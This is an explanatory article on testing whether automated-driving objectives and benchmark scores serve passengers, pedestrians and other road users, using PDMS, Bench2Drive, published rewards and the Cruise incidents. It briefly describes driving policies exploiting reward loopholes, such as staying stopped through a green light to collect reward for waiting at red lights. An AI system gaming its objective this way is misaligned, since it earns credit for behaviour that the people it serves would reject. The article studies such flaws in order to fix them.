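# Measuring whether a driving policy's objective matches the interests of passengers, pedestrians and other road users

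## What a driving objective is and what it would mean for it to match people's interests

An automated car has to decide, many times a second, how hard to accelerate or brake and where to steer. Engineers cannot specify the right choice for every situation, so they usually define a score that is high for good driving and low for bad. A training process, or a search running on the car's computer, then looks for driving that maximises the score. The driving objective is the expected value of this score. Passengers want to arrive soon and in comfort. Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers want the car to keep clear of them and not to hold them up. The score may not reflect these interests, and a car can be excellent at maximising a score that leaves some of these people out.

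### The parts of an objective

A *policy*, written π, is the rule or trained model that chooses the car's next action from what it perceives. When a policy drives, it produces a *trajectory*, τ: where the car was, what it did and what followed. The designer attaches a *reward* to each time step for what has just happened. Engineers who build planners tend to work with the negative of the reward, which they call *cost*, and minimise it. The *utility function* G gives one number for the whole trajectory, often simply the sum of the rewards:

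G(τ) = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

The same policy will have an easy trip one day and a hard one the next, so its quality is an average over starting situations and over the ways traffic can unfold:

J(π) = E[G(τ)]

J is the objective. Nobody can observe it directly, but averaging G over many drives gives an estimate of it. This vocabulary comes from *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the rewards that researchers had given to simulated and experimental cars.

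A toy objective for a 10 km trip might give +1 for each kilometre and −50 for a collision, which ends the trip. A completed trip scores 10, a car that stays parked scores 0, and a drive that crashes halfway scores 5 − 50 = −45. A policy that completes the trip 90% of the time and crashes halfway the other 10% has an expected score of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−45) = 4.5. The measured outcomes that enter the objective, here distance and collisions, are its *attributes*, and +1 and −50 are their *weights*. Together the weights set an *exchange rate*, in which one collision cancels the reward for 50 km of driving.

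### A scoring formula in current use

Real objectives have more parts. One of the most widely used is the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS, which *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced as the score of a driving benchmark of the same name. The planner under test receives real sensor recordings from one moment in traffic and commits to a plan for the next four seconds. A simulator carries out the plan while every other road user repeats its recorded motion, whatever the car does. This is close to *open-loop* scoring, which judges one fixed plan; in *closed-loop* scoring the car acts, sees the result and plans again. For each scene,

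PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

The two factors in front, NC and DAC, work as pass-or-fail gates. NC is 0 if the car is at fault in a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. The brackets contain a weighted average of EP, TTC and C. EP is progress along the route, as a share of what a rule-based reference planner could achieve without colliding or leaving the road. TTC (time-to-collision) drops from 1 to 0 if, at any moment, the car would hit something within a set time by holding its speed and heading. C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within limits.

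A plan that makes 0.8 of the possible progress and is otherwise faultless scores 1 × 1 × (4 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.917. The same plan would score 0.458 if the car clipped a pole, and 0 if the car hit a cyclist and was at fault.

The formula applies to each scene separately, and *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying it to dataset averages. For example, suppose one plan is perfect and scores 1, while another hits a cyclist and leaves the road, and scores 0 even though its other subscores are 1. The mean score is 0.5, but averaging each of the two gates across the plans before applying the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25.

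The NAVSIM researchers took the 5/5/2 weights from an existing planner and an earlier competition, not from asking road users. They called the choice robust because the top three entries in their own challenge stayed in the same order under equal weights, but that does not show whether a passenger or a cyclist would accept the trade-offs.

Comparisons with human drivers also need care. The recorded humans average 94.8 out of 100 on the benchmark's test scenes, and *DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.54 for its planner. But the humans score 100 on both gates and on time-to-collision, and 99.9 on comfort. They lose nearly all their points on progress, where they score 87.5 because they moved forward more slowly than the reference planner could have. The benchmark's builders had also removed every scene in which the human scored below 80. An extended version of the score,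 EPDMS, adds gates for driving direction and traffic lights, and terms for lane keeping and a further comfort measure (*SparseDriveV2*, 2026).

### Where objectives sit in a driving system

In reinforcement learning, a policy drives in a simulator and an algorithm adjusts it towards behaviour that received more reward. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, reward the car at each step for the share of the route it has just completed. They multiply that reward by a factor below 1 while the car is breaking a soft rule such as the speed limit, and they end the episode at a collision, so the car can collect no more reward. Developers now also use benchmark scores as rewards. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, list planners trained with the benchmark score PDMS as the reward, and one, Qwen-Drive, whose developers changed the score's weights to 6/4/2.

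Planners use objectives while the car is moving. The classical method generates possible plans, computes a hand-designed cost for each and follows the one with the lowest cost. Many recent systems replace this cost with a *learned scorer*, a neural network that developers train to reproduce a measure of driving quality. The planner proposes candidate trajectories, the scorer rates them, and the car follows the one with the highest rating.

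The newest variant, described in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026), searches beyond the planner's candidates. It starts from the planner's chosen trajectory and samples 64 variations of its acceleration and turning. It scores all 64, keeps the best eight, samples again around those, and repeats the cycle five times for most planners. This makes the scorer an objective in the full sense, because the search looks for trajectories that score highly.

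### Objective and behaviour

A car's behaviour depends on both its objective and how well the optimisation worked, so watching the car is not enough to judge the objective.

Jaeger and colleagues trained cars in the CARLA simulator on two rewards, their own simple one and an older one that adds up many hints about good speed, position and orientation. They also varied the number of driving steps used for each policy update. With 256 steps, the older reward led to a driving score (route completion reduced for each infraction) of 34 and the simple reward to 21. With 1,024 steps and the same rewards, the order reversed, with the older reward at 2 and the simple one at 38. Scores varied widely between training runs, especially at the smaller setting, so the 13-point gap there is less reliable than the drop to 2. Jaeger and colleagues attribute that drop to the algorithm getting stuck in a local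 optimum, where on many routes the car did not drive at all. An evaluator who saw only one of the two settings would have drawn the wrong conclusion about at least one of the rewards.

A planner can therefore drive badly even when its objective is sound. When Rao and colleagues searched near plans that had scored zero on PDMS, they found a plan with a nonzero score in about half of cases. In those cases, PDMS gave the better plan a higher score, but the planner had not chosen it.

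The opposite error is more dangerous, because weak optimisation can hide a bad objective. Xu and colleagues found that scorers trained on a fixed list of trajectories looked strong when they only had to rank that list. When a search guided by those scorers could leave the list, it ended up with plans worse than the ones it started from. Even with the scorer that did work, they penalised straying far from the planner's proposal, because they expected the search to drift towards trajectories that the scorer overrates as it moved further away.

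In that experiment, the scorer failed to imitate PDMS accurately, and PDMS is itself only a stand-in for what people want. Optimising PDMS perfectly would remove the scorer's errors but expose the ways PDMS differs from people's interests. For example, Zhu and colleagues find planners whose PDMS rises while they keep less well to the correct direction of travel.

### What a match is

In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox defines a reward function as perfectly aligned if it ranks distributions over outcomes in the same order as the human stakeholder does. A stakeholder is anyone whose interests the driving affects. Distributions matter because no driving policy can guarantee a safe arrival, so an objective has to rank risky options correctly as well as finished trips.

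The toy objective ranks arriving above staying parked and staying parked above crashing, and nearly everyone would agree. But it also gives the policy that crashes on one trip in ten a score of 4.5, higher than the parked car's 0, though hardly anyone would board a car that crashes that often. Knox makes the same point with almost the same numbers.

An objective can also fail to match people's interests without a crash. Suppose one service always drops its passengers halfway, and another completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both earn 5 on the toy objective. Knox and colleagues raise this case against a very similar measure of progress. They would rather use the service that cancels, since a passenger whose ride never starts can at least make other plans.

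An objective matters only for how it ranks possible trips. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the ranking unchanged, but adding the same amount to every time step can change it a great deal, because trips differ in length. If the toy car gets an extra point for each minute on the road, crawling scores higher than arriving promptly. The similarity of two objectives' numbers is therefore not a reliable guide to whether they rank trips the same way.

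The definition assumes that people rank drives consistently, which is doubtful. Knox and colleagues concede that people find it hard to score drives in the way utility theory requires, though they can often say which of two drives is better. The definition also refers to only one stakeholder, but a street has many. A passenger late for a train and a parent walking a child to school may rank the same drive differently, and an objective cannot agree with both. Anyone claiming a match therefore has to specify whose ranking the objective matches, or what rule combines several rankings. The strongest tests use cases on which everyone agrees, because an objective that gets those wrong is wrong no matter whose interests count.

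### How a match fails

Sometimes an objective omits an outcome that matters to people. The toy objective gives a full 10 points to a collision-free trip even if it takes three hours, the car runs every red light and the passengers get sick. The original PDMS also omits traffic lights and stop signs, as the NAVSIM researchers acknowledge.

Sometimes an objective includes all the relevant outcomes but weights them wrongly. The toy objective penalizes collisions, for example, but a penalty equivalent to 50 km per collision is far too small.

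Sometimes optimisation also produces a *loophole*, behaviour that scores well although the people affected would reject it. If the toy objective counts kilometres on the odometer, a car that circles the block all day scores higher than one that drives to its destination. Jaeger and colleagues saw a real case with the older reward in their comparison, which rewarded the car at every moment it stood still at a red light. Some policies learned to stay stopped through the green light and wait for the next red.

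Most loopholes arise because the designer left out an outcome or weighted it badly, so the three problems overlap. Loopholes are still worth treating separately because an evaluator can find a missing outcome or a bad weight by reading the objective and doing arithmetic, while a loophole tends to go unnoticed until a policy is optimised hard enough to exploit it.

### The first systematic check

Knox and colleagues were the first to examine published driving rewards as a group, in a survey released in 2021 and published in final form in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. They collected 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues and some from respected driving venues. They picked 10 of these, arbitrarily by their own account, and tried to reconstruct each reward in full. This mostly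 meant writing to the papers' authors, because only one of the 10 papers thoroughly described its reward, time step, discounting of later rewards and conditions for ending a drive.

They then applied eight checks. Failing any of five of them reveals a flaw in the reward itself:

- It contains *reward shaping*, extra reward for behaviour thought helpful, with no assurance that the extra leaves the best policy unchanged.
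- It ranks two trajectories against a clear human consensus.
- It tolerates more risk than people do.
- It has a loophole that a policy can learn.
- It lacks an attribute that matters.

The remaining three only raise a warning: two attributes measure the same outcome, the designers tuned the reward by trial and error until the car drove as they wanted, or the published description is incomplete. The preprint also classed missing attributes as a warning, but the journal version classes them as a flaw.

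The results were poor, and some rewards even scored a crash above staying parked. But the survey covered research prototypes of that period, one of them built for a racing video game. Its results are weak evidence about the cars now on public roads, whose objectives it did not cover. The authors also admit that some of their judgements were subjective, especially about which attributes a driving reward must have.

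The survey's more lasting point is that Knox and colleagues had not yet found any research on how to measure whether one utility function serves a given set of stakeholders better than another, and by how much. As far as they could tell from anecdote, designers trained a car, watched it drive and thought about what in the reward might explain the behavior they disliked.

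## Listing the people affected and the outcomes the objective must count

An evaluator can start without a car or a simulator, by listing everyone the driving affects and what each of them could gain or lose, then checking whether the objective measures each of those outcomes. If an outcome isn't measured, two drives that differ only in that outcome get the same score, however much the difference matters to the people affected.

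### From people to attributes

Knox and colleagues name passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, people in other cars and nearby residents as possible stakeholders, along with taxi firms, manufacturers, regulators and even the bodies that fund the research. The list, and the weight each group deserves, will differ between vehicles and regions, so an evaluator has to draw it up for one service in one area. For a city robotaxi it might start like this:

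- Passengers want to arrive soon and unhurt, without feeling sick or frightened.
- Pedestrians want to cross safely, without a fright or a long wait.
- Cyclists want room when a car overtakes, and a cycle lane with no cars standing in it.
- Other drivers want a car they can predict, which does not brake for no reason or hold them up.
- Disabled road users may need more time to cross, a clear dropped kerb or a pick-up point that a wheelchair can reach. A blind pedestrian cannot see that the car has stopped.
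- Emergency crews need a way past the car and access to the scene.
- Residents want little noise and no stream of empty cars through their street.
- The operator wants low energy and repair bills.
- The regulator wants lawful driving, and an honest account when something goes wrong.

Each interest then needs an attribute computable from a recorded or simulated drive. For the overtaken cyclist, this could be the smallest sideways gap in metres and the car's speed at that moment. For a blocked crossing, it could be the number of seconds the car stands there while somebody waits. Delay to other people is harder to compute because it requires comparing the drive with the same traffic without the car. A few interests, such as the regulator's in honest reporting, have no attribute that can be computed from a drive. They should still stay on the list, with a note of who is responsible for them.

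### Three current scores in the table

The table below applies this to three scores. The first is PDMS, the NAVSIM benchmark score.

The second is the driving score of Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes the score as the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each infraction, for example 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but runs one red light scores 70.

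The third comes from BehaviorBench, a test suite that Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, built from recorded traffic scenes. A drive scores 0 if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise the score is

0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × lane alignment + 0.3 × lane centring

A dash marks an outcome that the score leaves out.

| Who | Outcome | PDMS | Bench2Drive driving score | BehaviorBench |
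|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Arriving | Progress over four seconds | Share of route completed | Goal reached or not |
| Passengers | Comfort | Limits on acceleration and jerk | – (separate measure) | Comfort term |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | Being hit | At-fault collisions | Score halved for a pedestrian | Score of 0 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | Close passes, fear | Only on a collision course | – | – |
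| Pedestrians, disabled people | Waiting, blocked crossings | – | – | – |
| People in other vehicles | Being hit | At-fault collisions | Factor of 0.60 | Score of 0 |
| People in other vehicles | Delay | – | Slow driving, in one protocol | – |
| Anyone the car has hit | Further harm after the impact | – | – | – |
| Emergency crews | A clear way | – | Some routes test giving way | – |
| Residents | Noise, extra traffic | – | – | – |
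| Operator | Energy, wear | – | – | – |
| Regulator | Traffic lights | – | Factor of 0.70 | – |

All three scores cover arrival and collisions, but they cover little else that affects people outside the car. The extended score, EPDMS, also covers traffic lights but not waiting, delay or noise.

Other common measures have the same gaps. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that used CARLA and lists success rate, collision rate, lane deviation and driving score as the most common metrics. Official statistics are even narrower. Miles per collision, miles per fatality and miles per disengagement (a switch out of autonomous mode, often because a safety driver took over) each combine distance with a count of one bad event. Knox and colleagues note that this covers two of the eight attributes they consider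 important.

An evaluator can confirm by experiment that an objective omits an outcome. The original PDMS gives no weight to driving in the correct direction, so Zhu and colleagues took plans that followed the route and shifted them sideways into the oncoming lane at the same speed. They obtained 42 pairs that matched on everything else the score measures. The wrong-way plans travelled an average of 8.8 metres against traffic, and their mean score differed from that of the correct plans by about 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

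Conversely, a score can contain a term that reflects no interest of anyone in the table. Lane alignment and lane centring make up 80% of the BehaviorBench behaviour score, but no one on the street has an interest in the car being centred for its own sake. Staying in the middle of the lane is usually a sign of good driving. When the car passes a cyclist, though, good driving means moving over, and a centring term then lowers the car's score for giving the cyclist the room they want.

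### Collisions that are somebody else's fault

PDMS counts a collision only if the car is at fault. This rule makes practical sense because the recorded traffic in NAVSIM does not react, so a vehicle behind the car cannot brake when the car slows down. Counting the resulting crash would penalise the planner for a limitation of the simulator.

An injury is just as bad for the victim when the law blames someone else. Suppose a driver runs a red light and the automated car could avoid the crash by braking. If it crashes instead, but makes full progress and loses only its time-to-collision points, it still scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 12 = 0.583. If the same crash were its fault, it would score 0. The objective therefore sets a lower standard of defensive driving than most passengers, and the other driver, would want.

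How the objective treats fault also matters when the car's own behaviour provokes the crash. In August 2024 the robotaxi company Cruise recalled software that could make a car brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind. The recall notice, *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), covers 1,194 vehicles and lists an increased risk of a crash as the consequence. An objective would not count such crashes if it used a fault rule that blames whoever runs into the car in front. It would be better to count every collision as harm and record fault separately, since fault matters mainly to the operator, who may have to pay. Counting the collisions a car provokes requires a simulator in which other drivers react to it.

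An evaluator needs to read both a benchmark's scoring formula and its rule for ending a drive. The BehaviorBench formula refers only to at-fault collisions, but as Distelzweig and colleagues describe the test, a drive ends as soon as the car collides with anyone. A car that somebody else hits therefore never reaches its goal, so it also scores 0.

### Harm without contact

Much of what people outside the car dislike involves no collision, and the time-to-collision term in PDMS covers only part of it. For example, a car that overtakes a cyclist with 30 centimetres to spare may terrify the cyclist, but it loses no points because it is on a parallel course and would not hit the cyclist if it held its speed and heading.

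PDMS does not count the risk to a person with a pushchair who has to walk into the traffic to get round a car stopped across a pedestrian crossing. The car is on the road, has driven smoothly and has hit no one. Its score may drop a little because it is making no progress, but that reflects a loss to its passengers.

To count delays to pedestrians and cyclists, an evaluator has to change the simulator so that they react to the policy's driving, or measure on real streets. Adding a delay term to the formula is not enough, because simulated pedestrians who repeat recorded walks cannot wait, step back or give up on crossing in response to the policy's driving. BehaviorBench lets other vehicles react, but its pedestrians and cyclists still replay their recordings.

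Bench2Drive reacts to the car at every step and reports a separate measure called Efficiency. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* as the car's speed as a percentage of the speed of nearby traffic, averaged over 20 points along the route. This is a fair measure of passengers' progress but a poor measure of whether the car delays others, because a car at the head of a queue also slows the nearby traffic, so its percentage need not fall.

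### Progress, law and passenger experience

Some outcomes clearly belong in the objective but are hard to quantify. Knox and colleagues had trouble with each of the three they tried.

The obvious attribute for **progress** is the share of the route covered. Every kilometre then counts the same, so a service that always stops halfway gets the same average credit as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Bench2Drive's route completion works this way. BehaviorBench avoids the problem by giving credit only for reaching the goal, but a car that stops at the corner of the destination street then gets no more credit than one that never set off.

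Giving later kilometres more credit does not fully solve the problem either. Knox and colleagues suspect that a drop-off is generally worst when it is far from both the starting point and the destination. If so, the value of a trip should first fall below that of staying at home and then rise near the end, which a measure that only increases cannot reflect. How far the value should fall depends on the errand. A passenger stranded on the way to a pharmacy loses much more if they need urgent medicine than if they want a snack. The car will rarely have this information, though passengers could choose to indicate that a trip is important.

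**Obeying the law.** The objective could count each offence as the penalty the law sets for it. But penalties include fines, hours lost to police and courts, and sometimes prison time, and there is no obvious way to convert one into another. They also leave out the harm an offence does to other people. Adding that harm risks counting a crash twice, once as a collision and once as an offence. Someone also has to encode the traffic law of every region where the car drives.

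Benchmark designers have mostly avoided these difficulties by choosing a few rules and a simple penalty for breaking them. The original PDMS deducts nothing for running a red light, Bench2Drive deducts 30%, and EPDMS deducts the entire score. None of these figures comes from the penalties in a traffic code, and all three scores omit most traffic law.

**Passenger experience.** A passenger whose driver brakes late may spend a second or two wondering whether the driver has seen the obstacle, which is unpleasant even if nothing goes wrong. A survey after each ride could detect this, but self-reports are biased and passengers would tire of the questions. Knox and colleagues suggest looking at whether passengers use the service again, though they are unsure exactly what the attribute should measure.

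Current scores use limits on the car's motion instead. Many take these limits from nuPlan, a planning benchmark whose designers fitted limits on acceleration, jerk and turning to recorded human driving. Late braking passes such a test if the braking is gentle enough. The test may also hardly distinguish between plans. Only 0.14% of the NAVSIM runs that Zhu and colleagues examined failed on comfort.

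### A comfort measure that rewarded standing still

Including a measure for an outcome can still mislead, as Bench2Drive's comfort score shows. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues compared comfort with driving score across twenty published methods and found a correlation of −0.73, so methods with higher driving scores tended to have lower comfort scores. The method with the highest comfort score, 51.5, had one of the lowest driving scores, 30.5. The methods with the best driving scores had comfort scores near 20.

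The researchers think this result reflects a flaw in the measure, not that good driving is unpleasant for passengers. The measure's limits come from ordinary human driving, while Bench2Drive's routes stage emergencies in which the right response is often to brake hard or swerve sharply. The measure also treats exceeding a limit slightly the same as exceeding it by a lot, and a car that does not move stays within every limit.

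In a separate analysis for *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) reran eight driving models, recorded their motion in detail and found mistakes in the code. The code treats the recordings as having 10 frames a second when they have 20, which doubles the calculated jerk. It also compares turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which makes the rates about 57 times too large. As a result, almost every second a car moved counted as uncomfortable, and every second it stood still counted as comfortable.

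With the uncorrected code, comfort scores correlated at 0.97 with the share of time a car spent stationary. The two models with the highest comfort scores, UniAD and VAD, stood still for nearly half the time and had the lowest driving scores of the eight models. Correcting the code lowered the correlation to 0.66. It stayed that high because the measure scores comfort second by second, and each second a car is stuck counts as comfortable. When the researchers scored each stretch of road instead, the correlation fell to 0.06.

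The researchers designed the new version to remove that link, so the 0.06 does not show that it measures comfort well. Comfort should fall as speed rises, which provides a more useful check. It did under the corrected measure, with a correlation of −0.69, while the original measure showed no clear relationship. After allowing for speed, the researchers could no longer detect a conflict between comfort and driving score. With only eight models, a weak conflict could still exist, and neither version is based on what passengers say about a ride.

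An empty cell means that the objective is indifferent to an outcome and does nothing to protect it, but the outcome may still be good. In the same comparison, CaRL was the smoothest model for its speed even though its reward has no comfort term.

Before adding any attribute, the evaluator can work out what a parked car would score on it. If the parked car gets full marks, as it does for comfort and most safety terms, the objective also needs a progress term, and the attribute's score should not accumulate over time.

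### Counting one harm twice

A long list of attributes risks counting the same outcome twice. Knox and colleagues give the example of an objective that penalizes both collisions and repairs to the car. Both penalties include the damage the car suffers in a crash. Dropping either one would leave a gap, because the collision penalty also covers injured people and damaged property, and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear.

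Counting the same damage in two terms of the objective can change what the car does. Suppose the car must either hit a bollard, causing $800 of damage to itself, or scrape a garden fence, causing $1,000 of damage to the fence and none to itself. Hitting the bollard costs less, but if both terms include the car's own damage, the objective counts that damage as $1,600 and the car scrapes the fence instead. The designer may have meant only to be thorough, but the double counting protects the operator's property at the fence owner's expense.

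Knox and colleagues recommend splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and damage to the car. The objective can then omit the penalty for damage to the car, since the repair term already includes it. Double counting is easier to spot in the table than in a formula because the overlapping attributes appear in the same cell.

### What happens after the first impact

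On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. According to recall documents published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the robotaxi steered right and braked hard but still struck her. Its software then wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over, dragging her forward. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car dragged her about six metres and that she survived with injuries.

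Pulling over after a minor scrape makes sense because it clears the lane for other drivers and emergency crews. But if a person is under the car, any movement may be disastrous. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* describes a defect in which a car may pull over when it should stay where it is, increasing the risk of injury.

This was primarily a failure of perception. Exponent, the engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the car's software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had struck her and miscalculated the car's own position. The recall documents do not specify what objective, if any, the software was maximising when it selected the pullover. But at that moment it had no representation of the outcome that mattered most, a person still in contact with the car.

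The scores in the table would not have revealed it. In PDMS, an at-fault collision with a person already brings the score to 0, so nothing the car does afterwards can lower it. BehaviorBench ends the drive at the collision. Bench2Drive is worse, because a route can continue after an infraction and the car can gain points by driving on. A car that hits a pedestrian 40% of the way along and stays put scores 40 × 0.5 = 20. If it drives on and finishes without another infraction, it scores 100 × 0.5 = 50.

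After the crash, the regulator also had an interest in an honest account. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one reason the state gave was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. The investigation report that Cruise commissioned has an 86-page technical analysis and a 109-page legal part. Koopman (2024) writes that much of the legal part is about who knew what and who said what to whom. No driving score could have included the failure to disclose, which is a reason to keep such interests on the list even without an attribute for them.

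### Finding the outcomes nobody thought of

People who design an objective tend to think of outcomes they have experienced themselves, usually as drivers or passengers. Interviews are the most direct way to find the outcomes they miss. They should include people who never ride in the car, such as wheelchair users, cyclists on the route, fire crews and parents outside a school. Asking about a particular encounter ("what did you do when the car stopped there?") is likely to reveal more outcomes than asking what a good automated car would be like.

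Complaints can cover events that cause no damage and so don't appear in crash records. When NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, it had two crash reports and also identified two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

Incident files, such as crash reports and recalls, are best read one event at a time, from well before the impact until well after it. If a harm has no matching row in the list, the evaluator adds one. The 2023 collision adds a row for further injury after an impact, and the 2024 recall adds one for sudden braking in front of someone close behind.

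Value-sensitive design, which the computer scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed from the 1990s onwards, gives this search more structure. It separates direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. Designers identify the values at stake for each group, study how people in each group experience the system, and examine which technical choices support or damage those values. For a car, most of the people in the table are indirect stakeholders, and the method requires designers to consider them before choosing a formula.

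Even a careful search will miss some people or outcomes. Children and visitors rarely file complaints, and a new service has no incident records. Knox and colleagues mention a fallback from earlier AI safety research, which is to penalise a policy for how much it changes its surroundings, but they caution that this can distort behaviour much as reward shaping does. The more dependable approach is to add rows to the table as reports come in and record why any cell is left empty.

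## Testing an objective with pairs of trips and acceptable crash rates

An objective can count every outcome that matters and still give one of them far too little weight. Two tests expose the worst cases using only the objective's formula and some arithmetic. The pair test takes two drives that nearly everyone would rank the same way and checks whether the objective ranks them that way too. The indifference test calculates the crash rate above which the objective scores driving lower than leaving the car parked.

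### A crash halfway against staying parked

People compare two drives more reliably than they score one, so Knox and colleagues test an objective on pairs. If people agree that drive A is worse than drive B, the objective's utility function G must satisfy G(A) < G(B). A single pair that violates this condition, even with a tie, proves that the objective is flawed.

In their pair, drive A goes well until the car crashes halfway to the destination, and in drive B the car never leaves its parking space. Barring an emergency, everyone with an interest in the trip would choose B. Knox says in his lecture that searching for such mismatches is the most powerful method he knows for finding misalignment in a reward function.

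The toy objective, which gives +1 for each kilometre and −50 for a collision, passes this test. A 10 km trip that ends in a crash halfway scores 5 − 50 = −45, and staying parked scores 0. If the designer cuts the penalty to 3, the crash scores 5 − 3 = 2, and the objective ranks a certain crash above staying parked.

The result can depend on the trip. Even with the penalty at 50, a crash halfway through a 120 km motorway journey scores 60 − 50 = 10, so the objective fails here despite passing in town. An evaluator should therefore include the longest trips the service will offer. Placing the crash close to the destination also helps, because by then the car has collected most of its reward.

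### From a ranking to an acceptable crash rate

Passing the pair test shows only that the objective prefers no trip to a certain crash. Real trips carry a small chance of a crash, and the evaluator needs to know how large a chance the objective would accept. This takes a third drive, C, in which the car arrives safely. The choice is now between staying parked for certain and a gamble that gives C with probability p and the crash otherwise. Utility theory assumes that some value of p makes the two options equally good:

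G(B) = p·G(C) + (1 − p)·G(A)

This value is the *indifference point*. Solving for it gives

p = (G(B) − G(A)) / (G(C) − G(A))

For the toy objective, p = (0 + 45) / (10 + 45) = 0.818. A policy that maximizes this objective would send the car out whenever its chance of arriving was better than 81.8%, even if it crashed on up to 18.2% of trips.

A distance is easier to judge than a probability. For every crash, the car completes p/(1 − p) trips and half of the one that ends badly, so

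km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

On the toy objective this is (4.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 50 km, the same number as the penalty. The two numbers always match when the car earns one point per kilometre. If the penalty is P points, a car that drives P kilometres between crashes earns P points and loses P points, so it scores the same as a parked car, whatever the length of its trips. Anyone who sets the penalty therefore also sets an acceptable crash rate, even if they only meant to discourage crashes.

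Knox and colleagues base their human crash rates on police-reported crashes in the United States in 2014 and 2015. The rounded ratios they give imply that sober drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group that crashes most often, drive very roughly 75,000 km per crash. For legally drunk drivers of that age, the researchers assume 37 times the risk, or about 2,000 km per crash. They treat these rates as rough bounds on what American society tolerates, since the law allows sober 17-year-olds to drive but not drunk ones.

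The crash rates are over ten years old and leave out unreported crashes, but the corrections would have to be enormous to matter here. The toy objective's penalty is 50, and it would have to be about 2,000 to be as strict as the drunk teenager's record and about 75,000 to match the sober teenager's.

A low crash penalty also means that making a fairly safe car safer barely raises its score. Suppose a better policy halves the crash rate from one in 50,000 km to one in 100,000 km. The toy objective's score rises by only 0.0005 points per kilometre, while driving that kilometre earns 1 point. A habit that gains slightly more than 0.0005 points per kilometre could therefore cancel the whole safety improvement and still raise the overall score.

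### What published rewards accepted

Knox and colleagues could run the calculation on only nine of the ten rewards they had reconstructed, because a crash appeared to be impossible in the tenth paper's task. The scores in the table are rounded, and they can be compared only within a row because the rewards use different scales.

| Reward, by task or system | Parked | Crash halfway | Higher score |
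|---|---|---|---|
| Junctions with a blocked view (2018) | −1 | −10.1 | Parked |
| LeTS-Drive, driving among crowds (2019) | −120 | −2,342 | Parked |
| CARLA simulator's first reward (2017) | 0 | 501 | Crash |
| CIRL, city driving (2018) | 0 | 16,900 | Crash |
| Racing video game (2018) | 0 | 532,980 | Crash |
| Roundabout (2019) | −50 | 602 | Crash |
| Highway driving (2019) | 0 | 670 | Crash |
| Hierarchical city planner (2020) | −3,711 | 175 | Crash |
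| City driving from camera images (2020) | 25 | 599 | Crash |

Seven of the nine reward functions give a higher score to the trip with the crash. Knox and colleagues don't hold the racing game to real-world safety standards, and excluding it leaves six of eight. They did not calculate scores for the other nine papers in their survey, but after reading those papers' reward functions, they expected a similar proportion to fail.

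The rewards fail for different reasons. In the CARLA reward, as the researchers reconstructed it, the car earns 1 point per metre and loses 0.00002 points for total collision damage, so driving a fiftieth of a millimetre offsets the penalty for wrecking the car. In CIRL, the car loses 100 points for hitting a pedestrian, but at 60 km/h it earns 60 points every tenth of a second, so it recovers the loss in less than two-tenths of a second.

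The hierarchical planner's reward has a different problem. It penalizes a stationary car for every second below its target speed, so a parked car scores nearly 4,000 points lower than one that crashes. The designer should therefore look at the penalty for standing still as well as the collision penalty.

The two rewards that pass the pair test do badly on the indifference test. The junction reward allows one crash every 0.11 km, and LeTS-Drive allows one every 1.02 km. LeTS-Drive is the strictest of the nine, but the crash rate it allows is still about 2,000 times the estimated rate for drunk teenage drivers.

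These distances depend on assumptions. LeTS-Drive's penalty grows with the square of the car's speed, and the calculation assumes a crash at 1.35 metres per second, about walking pace. If the crash happens at 10 metres per second and nothing else changes, the accepted distance rises to about 45 km. (The paper prints −515.71 as LeTS-Drive's crash score, but its formula gives −2,342, and only that value leads to the published 1.02 km.)

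The junction reward becomes more lenient toward crashes if the designer allows more time. It subtracts 0.01 points for each fifth of a second, so a parked car loses 1 point by the 20-second limit. Its designers allowed 60 seconds when the view was blocked. With that limit, the parked car loses 3 points, and the accepted distance falls from 0.11 to about 0.05 km even though the collision penalty is the same. A time penalty makes waiting worse, so it raises the crash risk that the objective accepts.

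None of these adjustments brings any reward close to 2,000 km. The result applies to research prototypes, but for them it does not depend on a debatable assumption.

### The case for a small penalty

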